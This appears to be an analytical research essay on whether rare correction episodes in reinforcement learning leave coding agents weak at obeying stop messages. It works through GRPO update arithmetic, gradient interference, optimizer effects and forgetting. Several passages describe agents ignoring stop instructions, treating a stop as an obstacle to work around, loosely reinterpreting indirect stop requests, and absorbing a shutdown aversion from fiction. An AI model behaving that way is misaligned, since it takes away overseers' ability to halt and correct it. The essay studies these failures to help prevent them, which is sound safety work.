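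Interruption rates of 5% to 9% amount to 50 to 90 per 1,000 turns, against one correction per 1,000 episodes in the hypothetical run. The units differ. The median turn lasted only about 45 seconds and one job can take many turns, so the share of whole jobs in which someone steps in is probably higher. Among Anthropic's own staff, human interventions averaged 3.3 per session in December 2025, down from 5.4 in August. All these figures come from one company's product, which people use overwhelmingly for software, where mistakes are comparatively easy to spot. They also measure how often people intervene, not how often the agent complies. If a stop button halts the software directly, the model cannot disobey, and its deference shows only in what it does next.

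It is unknown whether such logs enter training, and Anthropic does not address the question in its study. Kokotajlo assumes in his forecast that a future developer will train partly on records of earlier models doing real work. If Claude Code's logs entered training in their natural proportions, corrections would be far more common there than in any of the open mixtures, and premise 2 would be much weaker. A developer might instead filter out interrupted turns as unfinished work, as NVIDIA does with attempts that run out of time. To use interrupted turns for reinforcement learning, someone would have to decide how to score an agent on a task its user did not let it finish.

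## How the size of each training update depends on success rates

Two episodes that earn the same reward can change an agent's weights by very different amounts. Under the policy gradient, the size of an update depends on the advantage, which depends on how often the agent already succeeds in that situation. The episode counts in the hypothetical run, 999,000 for tasks and 1,000 for corrections, therefore don't alone determine how much training strengthens each disposition.

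### The expected update

The simplest model of a disposition has one adjustable number, θ, which sets the probability p that an attempt succeeds:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

Statisticians call θ a logit. It is 0 when success and failure are equally likely, and about 2.9 when the agent succeeds 95% of the time. Suppose that a success earns a reward of 1, a failure earns 0, and the baseline is the average reward, p. The policy gradient then has two terms:

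- A success occurs with probability p. Its advantage is 1 − p, and the gradient of its log-probability with respect to θ is also 1 − p, so it contributes (1 − p)².
- A failure occurs with probability 1 − p. Its advantage is −p and its gradient is also −p, so it contributes p².

Weighting each contribution by its probability gives the expected update:

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

The product p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, is largest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.25. It falls to 0.0475 at p = 0.95 and to about 0.001 at p = 0.999. An agent that reliably completes a task learns almost nothing from completing it again, because the success was expected and its advantage is close to zero. A failure would have a large negative advantage, but failures are rare.

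The original GRPO divides each advantage by a standard deviation that is close to √(p(1 − p)) for a yes/no reward in a large group. This changes the expected update to √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.5 at p = 0.5 and 0.218 at p = 0.95. Updates therefore fall off less steeply than they would without this division for tasks that the agent almost always or almost never completes.

Real groups are small, often eight or 16 attempts. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derive the exact update for a group of any size. If k of G attempts succeed, the GRPO update is

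(√(k(G − k)) / G) × (average gradient of the successes − average gradient of the failures)

The first factor is the group's standard deviation, so the update scales with how evenly the scores split. Bay and Yearick also simulated training on 6,000 prompts, each with a single logit. After 150 steps, the quarter of prompts that were hardest at the start averaged a success rate of 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it.

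### Groups that give no update

For a yes/no reward, the probability that a group's scores are identical, and so give no update, is

p^G + (1 − p)^G

The first term is the chance that all G attempts succeed, and the second is the chance that all fail. Other parts of the algorithm, such as a penalty for moving too far from an earlier version of the model, can still change the weights.

| Success rate p | Expected update, p(1 − p) | With division, √(p(1 − p)) | Groups of eight with no update |
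|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0099 | 0.099 | 92% |
| 5% | 0.0475 | 0.218 | 66% |
| 20% | 0.16 | 0.4 | 17% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.8% |
| 95% | 0.0475 | 0.218 | 66% |
| 99.9% | 0.0010 | 0.032 | 99% |

The formulas are symmetrical around 50%, so a behaviour the agent shows 5% of the time gets the same expected update as one it shows 95% of the time, even though the first is much further from 100%.

### The run with one stop in a thousand

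Suppose that the hypothetical coding agent passes its tests in 95% of ordinary episodes and obeys half of the stop messages. Without division by the standard deviation, the ratio of task reinforcement to deference reinforcement is

999 × 0.0475 / 0.25 ≈ 190

With the division, in large groups, it is

999 × 0.218 / 0.5 ≈ 440

Both ratios are well below the 999 to 1 ratio of episodes. The run uses groups of eight, which lowers the second ratio further, to about 250 to 1. Bay and Yearick calculate that a group of eight gives 54% of the large-group update at a success rate of 95%, and 93% at a success rate of 50%. Without the division, a small group shrinks both updates by the same factor, so the ratio stays at 190 to 1. About 42,000 task groups give an update and the other 66% give none, while nearly all of the 125 stop prompts give one.

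If the agent obeys only 1% of stop messages, 92% of the stop groups also give no update, and only about 10 of the 125 prompts contribute anything. Without the division, the ratio rises to about 4,800 to 1. The division would reduce it to 2,200 to 1 in large groups, but only to about 4,500 to 1 in groups of eight, because rescaling can't produce an update from a group with no successes.

The next table gives the ratio for these cases and two others.

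| Tasks completed | Stops obeyed | Without division | With division, large groups | With division, groups of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50% | 190 | 440 | 250 |
| 95% | 1% | 4,800 | 2,200 | 4,500 |
| 99.9% | 50% | 4 | 63 | 6 |
| 50% | 50% | 999 | 999 | 999 |

Saturation, the shrinking of updates as a success rate approaches 0% or 100%, can therefore help or hinder deference. It narrows the gap, to as little as 4 to 1 in the third row, when the agent has nearly mastered its tasks and still obeys a fair proportion of stop messages. But if the agent hardly ever obeys, saturation makes the gap harder to close, because training has few examples of obedience to reinforce.

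These ratios compare how fast two dispositions are changing. They don't compare how strong the dispositions are. An agent that obeyed 99.9% of stop messages would get almost no reinforcement for deference, and would need almost none. A better measure of strength is the logit itself, after all the updates have accumulated. If the agent starts at even odds and each prompt moves θ by η × p(1 − p), where η is the step size, then after n prompts

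2θ + e^θ − e^(−θ) = ηn

Once θ is more than a few units, the term e^θ outweighs the others, and θ is roughly the natural logarithm of ηn. Multiplying the number of prompts by 999 then adds only about 7 to the logit. In this simple model, strength grows with the logarithm of the number of episodes, as in the weaker version of premise 3. The model gives each disposition its own logit, so it leaves out any effect of task updates on how the agent responds to a stop message. It also lets the success rate rise toward 100%, whereas a real agent may be unable to do some tasks.

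### When the agent rarely obeys

In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, Aphale and Liu (2026) calculate the success rate below which most groups of attempts at a prompt produce no update. It is 8.3% for groups of eight, 4.2% for groups of 16 and 2.1% for groups of 32. Doubling the group size only halves the threshold, so an agent that obeyed 1% of stop messages would need about 69 attempts at each prompt for half of the groups to produce an update.

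Their experiments include a coding model that fell below the threshold during training. A long course of supervised fine-tuning had raised its initial success rate but made its attempts more alike. During GRPO, its success rate fell from 8.5% at step 50 to 2% at step 200, and it later recovered only partly. The formula implies that 85% of groups gave no update at step 200, though this figure is calculated rather than logged. The similarity of the model's attempts may have contributed to the decline in other ways.

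Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues (2026) faced the same problem with a different rare behaviour in *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play*. They wanted models to notice and recover from errors planted in their reasoning. At first the models almost never did, so rewarding correct final answers taught them little. Li and colleagues had each model write short repairs while it could see both the correct and the corrupted reasoning, then trained it to imitate those repairs when it saw only the corrupted version. Recoveries became common enough for the reward to reinforce them. The same approach could make obedience to stop messages more frequent before reinforcement learning is used to strengthen it.

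Safety training is a closer parallel, because a model that always answers a request unsafely never produces a refusal to reward. To make refusals more frequent, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, added a system prompt during training that told the model to refuse harmful requests, then removed it for testing. They also graded answers on a five-point scale, which makes identical scores less likely than a yes/no reward does. They trained the model with an evolution strategy, which scores slightly altered copies of the model and moves the weights towards the alterations that did well. Training on only 30 prompts reduced unsafe output from a small reasoning model, though this is only indirect evidence about what would help GRPO.

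An agent that begins reinforcement learning after instruction training may already obey far more than 1% of stop messages. Developers could measure this rate by sending the model stop messages before reinforcement learning and counting how often it halts. The rate would be a better predictor of how fast deference will grow than the share of correction episodes in the training mixture.

### How often groups give no update in practice

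Groups that produce no update are common in real training runs. In *Where Groups Split*, Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues (2026) trained two sizes of model on mathematics and logic problems. In *EP-GRPO*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined the logs of a GRPO run on mathematics. In *Train Less, Learn More*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) counted only problems that the model failed on every attempt. Liu and colleagues measured the waste in training agents to call software tools.

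| Study | Training | Share with no update |
|---|---|---|
| Ellison and colleagues | Mathematics, 1.7 and 4 billion weights | 54% and 47% of groups |
| Ellison and colleagues | Logic, 1.7 and 4 billion weights | 63% and 57% of groups |
| Yu and colleagues | Mathematics | 59% of training steps |
| Zhang and colleagues | Reasoning, 1.5 and 7 billion weights | More than 35% of problems (all attempts failed) |
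| Liu and colleagues | Tool calling | About 80% of prompts |

The 66% in the hypothetical run falls within this range. Bay and Yearick also estimate a share of 44% for groups of eight on a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems, using another model's recorded success rates. Larger groups lower the share, but it would still be 17% with 64 attempts at each problem, because that model had solved some problems every time and others never.

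The share can also grow during training. In the run that Yu and colleagues examined, it rose from 53.6% in the early stage to 61.8% in the late stage. If developers did nothing, task reinforcement would fade as the agent improved. They have a strong incentive to prevent this, because they pay for every attempt whether or not it changes the weights.

### How developers keep task updates large

*DAPO* (2025), which describes a large open reinforcement learning system, introduced dynamic sampling. The system keeps generating groups, discarding those in which every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed, until it has a full batch of mixed groups. At a 95% success rate, the hypothetical run would have to generate about three groups for each one it kept.

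Dynamic sampling doesn't change the ratio of task to deference reinforcement if the replacement prompts come from the same mixture, because the discarded groups would have contributed nothing. But it keeps each training step at full size, so the agent gets more reinforcement of both kinds over a fixed number of steps. Its task drive keeps growing after ordinary GRPO would have run short of useful groups.

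Dynamic sampling does little to increase obedience to stop messages that an agent rarely obeys. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out that a fixed group size makes dynamic sampling discard most of the hardest prompts, which biases training towards prompts of middling difficulty. It proposes giving hard prompts more attempts. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) reports that on hard prompts, dynamic sampling also amplifies the push away from wrong answers more than the push towards right ones. An agent that nearly always ignored stop messages might therefore learn to avoid the specific ways of continuing that it had tried, such as editing the current file, without becoming much more likely to stop.

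Developers can also choose prompts of middling difficulty in advance. Aphale and Liu kept only coding problems that a trial model had solved in one to 14 of 16 attempts. Ellison and colleagues briefly trained a trial model on 512 prompts, measured how its success rate changed across the whole collection, and favoured prompts on which it was beginning to succeed after failing every attempt. For the smaller model on mathematics, this raised the share of groups that gave an update, from 46% to 61%. If selection kept the coding agent's success rate near 50%, the ratio in the hypothetical run would return to 999 to 1, as in the last row of the second table.

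Liu and colleagues save computing power by skipping prompts that the agent has recently solved in every attempt. For most of training, a prompt solved in every attempt during one pass through the data had a more than 80% chance of being solved in every attempt during the next. For tasks with several turns, the chance was more than 90%. If developers applied this rule to stop prompts, they would no longer check obedience once it looked perfect, though Liu and colleagues find that skipping prompts for just one or two passes is enough.

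Another approach is to give hard prompts more weight. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares training rules by the weight they give to an improvement in a prompt's success rate, p. Plain reinforcement learning gives a weight of 1 and GRPO gives 1/√(p(1 − p)). The weight under the paper's own method approaches 1/p as the number of attempts grows, so the expected update to a single logit approaches 1 − p and hard prompts get the largest updates. With eight attempts per prompt, the ratio in the hypothetical run would be about 100 to 1 if the agent obeyed half of the stop messages and about 740 to 1 if it obeyed 1%, compared with 4,500 to 1 under GRPO.

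Reweighting could therefore strengthen deference considerably, but only if the training mixture contains stop prompts and the agent sometimes obeys them, because the method still gives no update when every attempt fails. The open training mixtures list no stop prompts, so all of the extra weight would go to difficult tasks and other existing categories.

Some methods give an update even when all the scores agree. Zhang and colleagues replace the group's average with an estimate that is never exactly 0 or 1. After eight successes in eight attempts, the estimate is 0.9, so every attempt still scores above it and the algorithm reinforces them all. Training therefore keeps strengthening behaviour that the agent has already mastered, and the number of task episodes matters more than the p(1 − p) formula implies.

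These practices suggest that the 190-to-1 figure is too low for a run that developers have tuned for efficiency. Developers remove or replace easy tasks because the agent learns little from them, so the saturation that would narrow the gap may never last long.

### Credit for the steps within an episode

Because GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, one final score can reinforce or discourage hundreds of decisions in a coding episode. Yu and colleagues measured how often this gives individual steps an advantage with the wrong sign. They had a model attempt 500 mathematics problems and used a second model to judge each step without knowing whether the final answer was right. In correct solutions, 6.6% of the steps were wrong but got a positive advantage, while in incorrect solutions, 51.5% of the steps were right but got a negative one.

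Persistence can gain credit in the same way. Suppose that six of eight coding attempts pass, so each pass has an advantage of 0.25 and each failure −0.75. In five of the passing attempts and one of the failing ones, the agent retried a command after an error instead of reporting the problem. The net push towards retrying is

5 × 0.25 − 1 × 0.75 = 0.5

The update strengthens retrying even if it only happened to occur in attempts that passed for other reasons. If the agent had retried in all eight attempts, the positive and negative contributions would have cancelled exactly. Bay and Yearick's formula implies this more generally, because the update depends on the difference between successful and failed attempts.

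If a choice makes no difference to the outcome, the updates for and against it average out to zero over many groups. Accidental credit therefore mostly adds noise, which has many chances to cancel over 999,000 episodes. Training keeps reinforcing persistence because it often helps. An agent that gives up at the first error will seldom pass the tests. But the network may not distinguish useful retries from useless ones, in which case reinforcing the useful ones strengthens both.

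Noise is a bigger problem for the 1,000 correction episodes. The decision to halt may take up only a few of the thousands of tokens in an episode, but the reward for obeying a stop message also raises the probability of all the coding work that came before the message, and the penalty for disobeying lowers the probability of similar work. None of that work affected whether the agent obeyed, so these effects should cancel on average, but they are much less likely to do so with only 125 prompts.

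Step-level rewards address this by scoring parts of an episode separately. A scorer could credit a correct step in a failed attempt and withhold credit from a mistake in a successful one, which could produce an update even when every attempt gets the same final score. In a correction episode, it could base the reward on what the agent did immediately after the stop message rather than on the earlier coding work.

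Whether this strengthens deference depends on what the scorer measures. One that measures progress towards finished code would reward persistence more directly than an outcome reward does, and would give no credit for halting. Yu and colleagues note that models trained to judge individual steps need costly human labels, often work poorly outside the subject they were trained on, and give the agent another scorer to exploit. Their alternative calculates a signal for each token from how far the agent's probabilities have moved from those of an earlier model, but the final outcome determines the signal's direction. The method can therefore give some tokens more credit than others, but it can't independently identify when stopping was right.

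## Whether task training changes behaviour when a correction arrives

Premises 3 and 4 can be tested on an agent that stores its behaviour in a lookup table, with a separate entry for every situation. A coding episode changes only the entries for situations that came up in it. The 999,000 ordinary episodes in the hypothetical run contain no stop messages, so only the 1,000 correction episodes change what this agent does after receiving one.

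For the lookup-table agent, the frequency of corrections affects only how fast it learns to defer. If both dispositions start at even odds, a million episodes train its response to stop messages about as well as the first thousand train its persistence at coding. With enough further training, it will nearly always obey, however rare the corrections are. Premise 3 is therefore true of this agent partway through training, but not once it has trained for long enough. Premise 4 never applies, because after a stop message the agent consults only the entry for that situation.

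A neural network uses the same weights in every situation, so an update from a coding episode can also change its response to a stop message. This effect is called transfer, or interference when it makes the other behaviour worse. Transfer is also useful because it can help a network respond correctly to a stop message in unfamiliar words, for which a lookup table would have no entry. Whether premises 3 and 4 hold for a network depends on how much the habit of finishing tasks transfers to situations with a stop message.

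### A model with two weights

The smallest model with transfer has two weights, w and v. In an ordinary state, the logit for continuing is w. After a stop instruction, it is w + v. So w is a general tendency to continue, and v is the difference that the instruction makes. The agent obeys a stop instruction with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(w + v))

Suppose both weights start at 0, so the agent obeys half of all stop instructions. Task training then raises w to 5 while v stays at 0. The agent now obeys only 0.7% of stop instructions, although no episode rewarded it for ignoring one.

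Rewards can't easily repair this. By the p(1 − p) rule, the expected update towards stopping is now about 38 times weaker than at even odds, and 95% of groups of eight attempts would give no update. A supervised demonstration is much more effective because developers supply the right response instead of waiting for the agent to produce it. Its gradient is 1 − p, which is 0.993 here, near its maximum of 1. With the same step size, returning to even odds takes about 26 times as many rewarded episodes as demonstrations.

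The model assumes that task episodes penalised stopping. For w to rise, the agent must sometimes have quit ordinary tasks early and scored worse for it. An agent that already follows instructions may rarely quit without a reason, so w would hardly move. But NVIDIA's training against ending work too early suggests that some agents quit often enough for training to discourage it.

The model is also based on the assumption that all of w carries over to the stop situation. In the next table, w is 5 and only a share of it carries over. In the last column, the agent starts out obeying 99% of stop instructions (v = −4.6), as it might after instruction training.

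| Share of w that carries over | Stops obeyed if v = 0 | Stops obeyed if v = −4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None (lookup table) | 50% | 99% |
| 20% | 27% | 97% |
| 50% | 8% | 89% |
| All | 0.7% | 40% |

Including one stop episode per thousand, as in the hypothetical run, barely changes these figures. Under the plain policy gradient, v moves by less than 0.05 while w goes from 0 to 5. The figures depend most on what share of the task habit carries over and how strongly the agent responds to stop instructions at the start. That share could be negative if practice at some tasks made the agent more attentive to all instructions.

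### When one disposition holds back another

The two-weight model closely resembles one that Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) solved exactly in *Ray Interference*. Their agent faces two contexts, each with its own correct action. It has one weight for each context and a third, shared weight that favours the same action in both, so raising the shared weight helps in one context and hurts in the other. They measure interference by the cosine of the angle between the two contexts' gradients, which is 0 for unrelated gradients and −1 for exactly opposed ones. The cosine is −0.5 throughout in their model and about −0.7 in the two-weight model, so the conflict is somewhat stronger in the latter.

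If a is the success rate in one context and b the success rate in the other, and both contexts are equally common, performance in the context with rate a improves only while

2a(1 − a) > b(1 − b)

Otherwise the update makes it worse, even though every reward in that context favours the right action. Schaul and colleagues call this a winner-take-all region. If b is 50%, for example, a falls whenever it is below about 15%. A low success rate also weakens the learning signal, so the context with the lower rate falls further behind.

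The same inequality holds for the two-weight model, with a as the rate of obeying stop instructions and b as the rate of persisting in ordinary episodes. Making ordinary episodes 999 times as common multiplies the right-hand side by 999. The signal for deference is strongest when an agent obeys half of its stop instructions, but even that agent would then get worse at obeying until it persisted in about 99.95% of ordinary episodes. This is the strongest support that the mathematics of policy gradients gives premise 3, because frequency determines whether deference grows or shrinks as well as how fast.

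In this account, however, the agent still learns deference, but late. Once the dominant behaviour is nearly perfect, its gradient shrinks and the suppressed behaviour begins to recover, though the recovery can be extremely slow. When Schaul and colleagues started agents from low performance, 20% of the runs hit a plateau where the rate of progress fell to 0.00001 or less. With eight contexts instead of two, the agents went through several plateaus, each much longer than the one before. A developer who ended training during a plateau would release an agent that was excellent at its tasks but poor at deferring, even though longer training might have fixed the problem.

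Using a lookup table or a separate network for each context ended the sharing and removed the effect in these simulations. Supervised learning and choosing actions at random also removed it, because the agent's own behaviour then no longer determined what it learned from. Under supervised learning, the signal is proportional to 1 − a instead of a(1 − a), so it is largest for a behaviour that the agent never shows. The gradients interfere just as strongly under supervised learning, but the interference no longer produces a plateau.

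Schaul and colleagues caution that plateaus are not universal in deep reinforcement learning, even in complex settings. Some agents trained on many tasks at once show none, perhaps because the tasks help each other more than they interfere. A large language model also has billions of weights to represent "a stop message is present", compared with the three in their model. Developers could check for the problem by tracking obedience separately during training to see whether it stalls or falls while task scores rise.

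### Rare examples and the choice of optimizer

Both models so far use plain gradient descent, in which each weight moves in proportion to its gradient. Developers usually train language models with Adam, an optimizer that rescales each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradients. A weight that receives only small gradients can therefore still move at a normal pace.

Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, studied how this affects rare examples. When they trained a small language model to predict the next word, plain gradient descent made little or no progress on the rarest words, while Adam made progress on both common and rare words. They reproduced the gap with images of handwritten digits. Half of the images belonged to the ten ordinary digits, with about 5,000 images per digit.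 The other half belonged to some 10,000 invented classes, with five images per class. The common classes were about 1,000 times as frequent as the rare ones, almost the same ratio as in the hypothetical run. Gradient descent made almost no progress on the rare half, whereas Adam learned both halves.

For a simplified problem, they also proved how fast the error on each class shrinks. Under gradient descent, the error falls in proportion to 1/(f × t), where f is the class's frequency and t is the training time, so a class that is 1,000 times rarer takes 1,000 times as long to reach the same error. Under sign descent, a simple stand-in for Adam that moves each weight by a fixed amount in a direction set by the sign of its gradient, the error falls exponentially at a rate that doesn't depend on f.

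In that problem each class has its own weights. When the researchers added a bias shared by all inputs, the error on rare classes rose before it fell, the same kind of interference as in the two-weight model. Imbalance alone was not enough to cause this. When the examples were nearly unrelated to one another, gradient descent learned them all at the same speed.

Deference holds up much better when the two-weight model is trained with sign descent. Ordinary episodes push w up and stop episodes push v down. Because sign descent uses only the direction of each push, every step raises w by as much as it lowers v, so w + v stays constant. An agent that starts by obeying half of its stop instructions keeps obeying half as its persistence at tasks grows. When w reaches about 8.3, the stop episodes begin to outweigh the ordinary ones even in the gradient for w, and obedience rises. Under plain gradient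 descent, the same agent's obedience would have fallen to 0.7% by the time w reached 5.

This calculation assumes that every batch contains some stop episodes and that noise never reverses the direction of a gradient, so in practice Adam would protect deference less than calculated. The experiments by Kunstner and colleagues also concern supervised learning, where each rare example comes with its correct answer. In reinforcement learning, Adam can enlarge a small gradient, but it can't produce one from a group of attempts in which the agent never stopped. The result therefore weakens premise 3 most for an agent that already obeys fairly often.

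A developer could easily miss a failure on rare episodes. Kunstner and colleagues point out that with only two classes, slow progress on 1% of the data barely affects the average. In the hypothetical run, total disobedience would lower the average reward by at most 0.001.

### Extra weight on the same few examples

If rarity is the problem, one remedy is to give each rare example more weight in training. Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested what this does to a network that can fit all of its training data. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs in photographs, with 5,000 of each, and made errors on one class count up to 256 times as much as errors on the other.

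Early in training, networks predicted the more heavily weighted class more often. The effect faded, and after 1,000 passes through the data there was no clear relation between the weights and the share of test images that a network labelled as dogs. On average, 82% of the differently weighted networks agreed on a test image's label, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random starting point, so the weights made no more difference than the starting point did. The effect also faded in a language model that judged whether two sentences had the same meaning, although it took more than 100 passes to settle, compared with the usual three or four.

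The explanation comes from earlier theory about simpler networks. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, further training moves the boundary between the classes towards a position that depends on where the examples lie, not on how much each one counts. A penalty on large weights restored some of the effect because it keeps the boundary from settling there.

This seems to undermine premise 3, since counting an example 256 times is much like repeating it 256 times. But the number of different examples did matter. When Byrd and Lipton removed examples from one class, predictions shifted towards the class with more examples, and giving the remaining examples more weight did not shift the predictions back.

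For deference, the comparison suggests that the number of stop prompts in the hypothetical run, 125, matters more than the number of correction episodes, 1,000. Attempting each prompt 80 times instead of eight would produce more episodes but no new situations. This inference is tentative because the experiments used supervised learning and the fading appeared after far more passes than a typical reinforcement learning run makes. In a short run, extra weight on stop prompts could make a real difference while the agent still gets some of them wrong.

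### Forgetting a lesson that seldom comes up

An agent that has learned to defer might also stop deferring later in training. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) showed how agents forget rare disasters. In one of its test games, a player on a hill earns more for standing higher up but falls off after going too far to the right. The best policy is to move right when below a certain height and left when above it. A deep Q-network, which estimates the future reward of each action and usually takes the best one, learned this quickly. With further training, it switched to always moving right and kept falling off from time to time.

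The agent failed because it had learned to avoid the edge. Its recent experience no longer included any falls, so updates from the rest of the hill gradually overwrote what it had learned about the edge. An agent that stored its learning in a lookup table would not have forgotten. Replaying the falls more often did not help, but adding a second network that predicted danger did. This network was trained on an equal mix of dangerous and safe positions, and its predictions reduced the agent's reward near the edge.

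Policy-gradient agents can forget in the same way. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) trained one to play the video game Pong with the bottom of the screen off limits. A person, and later a classifier trained on that person's decisions, blocked every move into the zone and penalised the agent for trying. Long after it had mastered the game, the agent still attempted a forbidden move about once in 80 episodes, and the probability of such a move swung between one in a billion and 0.3 as learning continued. When the researchers froze its weights, the rate fell to about once in 330 episodes. When they also made it always choose its most probable action, it made no attempts.

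Those swings matter because developers release one particular set of weights. Two versions saved a short time apart could score equally well on tasks but respond very differently to a rare event. The frozen-weight result also suggests that a released agent would not keep forgetting unless developers trained it further.

An agent that learns to avoid a disaster, such as entering the forbidden zone, removes it from its own training data, but an agent that obeys stop messages doesn't prevent the overseer from sending more. The hypothetical run includes one stop in every thousand episodes, however well the agent behaves. Forgetting is a more serious risk if the stops disappear, for example because developers skip prompts that the agent always gets right, or because a later stage of training contains only tasks. The stops would also disappear if the agent learned to avoid provoking them, as the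 Pong agent learned to avoid the forbidden zone.

### Which pattern of behaviour spreads

The results so far compare one response with another in a fixed situation. A toy model from 2026 asks instead which general pattern of reasoning wins when training covers many environments. Its subject is reward-seeking, the habit of thinking about what will score well and acting on that. In each environment, the average reward is

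r × S + (1 − r) × L

where r is the share of attempts in which the agent reasons about reward, S is the average reward of those attempts, and L is the average reward of the rest, in which the agent relies on skills specific to the environment. Under the policy gradient, the logit of r grows in proportion to r(1 − r)(S − L). Reward-seeking therefore spreads while it pays better than the local skills do, and it spreads slowly while it is rare.

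Reward-seeking and local skills both improve with practice. Which comes to dominate depends on how common reward-seeking is at the start, how quickly each responds to training (its learnability), and how far an improvement in one environment transfers to others. If reward-seeking transfers well and local skills hardly transfer, adding environments has the same effect as making reward-seeking more learnable. Beyond a certain number of environments, reward-seeking dominates, and that number is larger when reward-seeking starts out rarer. The model treats each attempt as either reward-seeking or not and ignores any disadvantage from the extra reasoning. The source recommends testing the model on language models before taking its details seriously.

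The model does not include deference, but it can be extended to cover it. Let r be the share of attempts in which the agent follows a general rule to treat the overseer's latest instruction as binding. Ordinary episodes neither raise nor lower r, while stop episodes reward the rule. Training may also reward it when a user changes the requirements partway through a task, or when a prompt imposes awkward constraints. If the network treats all of these as cases of one rule, many environments without a stop message could also strengthen deference.

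Generalisation could equally favour the task drive. A rule such as "find a way around whatever is preventing completion" is rewarded in many difficult tasks, and it may transfer just as well. If the network represents a stop message as another obstacle, then each time the agent gets past a broken test suite or missing file, training strengthens the wrong response to being told to stop. Frequency would still matter, but the number of stop episodes would be a poor measure of how often training reinforces either rule.

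### What pretraining supplies

How common each pattern is at the start depends largely on pretraining. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that a language model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. As evidence, they cite studies in which the model's internal representations of traits such as sycophancy or sarcasm in ordinary text also influence the Assistant's behaviour. One of these studies found that models' representations of the Assistant are close to those of helpful, professional human characters.

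Such characters usually stop when a client tells them to. If the proposal is right, the agent already defers to ordinary stop instructions before it receives any reward, and v in the two-weight model starts well below zero.

Marks and colleagues predict that training a model on a response makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that response to that prompt. They use this to explain why models that learn to write insecure code on simple coding tasks can become hostile in unrelated conversations, and why the effect disappears if the prompts ask for insecure code. By this reasoning, a million well-executed coding tasks need not weaken deference, because a conscientious programmer would do the work well and would also stop when asked. Even a few episodes that reward ignoring a warning or getting round a restriction could weaken it.

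The same proposal gives less reason for optimism about shutdown and retraining. Marks and colleagues list comfort with being turned off or modified among the traits that rarely appear in fiction, and name HAL 9000, the film computer that kills astronauts who plan to disconnect it, as a bad role model. They also predict that an Assistant that prefers not to answer harmful requests will not want to be retrained to answer them. An agent could therefore pick up an aversion to shutdown from stories about machines, even if it has learned from human professionals to stop work when asked. Developers can try to change what agents learn this way by adding stories of AI systems that behave well, and Marks and colleagues cite a study in which more descriptions of benign AI in the pretraining data led to more benign assistants.

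How long this inheritance survives heavy reinforcement learning is uncertain. Marks and colleagues expect that far more of this later training could give a model goals that don't belong to any character. Their informal impression, based on experience at one company rather than measurement, is that the proposal did not become a worse guide during 2025, when such training grew substantially.

### Agents that weigh goals and agents that switch between them

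Under premise 4, the stronger disposition determines what the agent does, which assumes the agent compares the two. Kokotajlo distinguishes two ways an AI system could combine goals. In a weighted compromise, it cares about both goals and trades them off, like a person who gives 10% of their income to charity. In an if-else compromise, it pursues one goal when some condition holds and another goal otherwise. His example is a company that maximises profit but would turn to disaster relief if a disaster happened in front of its staff and people begged them for help.

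For an agent that makes a weighted compromise between deferring and finishing its task, premise 4 is roughly true. The agent stops if the weight it puts on deferring, multiplied by how much deferring matters in that case, exceeds the same product for finishing. More task training increases the weight on finishing, so the agent stops less often. But even if its disposition to finish is the stronger one, it can still stop when little of the task remains or when the overseer's reason for stopping is serious.

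For an agent with an if-else compromise, premise 4 can fail completely. If the agent switches from pursuing its task to deferring whenever it recognises a stop message, the strength of its task drive makes no difference, just as the lookup-table agent's coding entries make no difference. In the two-weight model, this is a network where none of w carries over. A network can learn this kind of conditional behaviour. Kokotajlo describes a small network trained to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. It learned to head for that corner and to look for the cheese only once it was there.

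Kokotajlo and two colleagues estimated how likely each kind of compromise was to feature prominently in the goals of Agent-3, a fictional AI system that does the work of research engineers. They gave 80%, 90% and 80% for if-else compromises, and 40%, 90% and 80% for weighted compromises. Only Kokotajlo thought if-else compromises clearly more likely than weighted ones, and most of the estimates allow for both in the same system. These are guesses, as the three say, but they give premise 4 little support as a general rule.

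Switching is also vulnerable because it depends entirely on the condition that triggers it. In another of Kokotajlo's examples, an AI system pursues reinforcement in 95% of circumstances and follows its written principles only in the 5% where they are explicit and unambiguous. An agent like this might stop when told "stop now" but carry on after "let's leave it there for today", interpreting the message in a way that lets it finish. Long task training could narrow the condition without weakening the response to a plain command. Rare corrections would then cause harm by leaving the boundary of the condition vague, since 125 prompts can't cover many of the ways people ask an agent to stop.

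If researchers raise the value of the unfinished work, for instance by sending the stop message when the task is 95% complete, an agent that weighs its goals should obey less often, while one that switches between them should obey about as often as before. If researchers make the message less direct, obedience should decline gradually in the weighing agent but drop sharply at some point in the switching agent.

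A switching agent may also fail to prepare for being stopped. Kokotajlo notes that his profit-maximising company would not draw up a disaster plan, because it has no interest in relief until the disaster arrives. Similarly, an agent whose deference becomes active only when a stop message arrives has no reason until then to save its work at safe points or to keep open the channel for that message.

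## Evidence from language models

To test the argument most directly, researchers would first measure how often an instruction-trained model obeys stop messages. They would then train four copies of it on tasks for the same number of episodes, with correction episodes making up 0%, 0.1%, 1% or 10% of each copy's total, and measure obedience again.

If obedience fell in the copy with no correction episodes, task training would be interfering with deference. If obedience also rose with the share of correction episodes, premise 3 would have strong support, but if 0.1% worked as well as 10%, rarity would hardly matter. To have an 80% chance of detecting a small effect, such as a fall in obedience from 99% to 97%, researchers would have to send about 760 stop messages to each version of the model. They would also need several training runs for each share, because runs with the same recipe can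 turn out differently.

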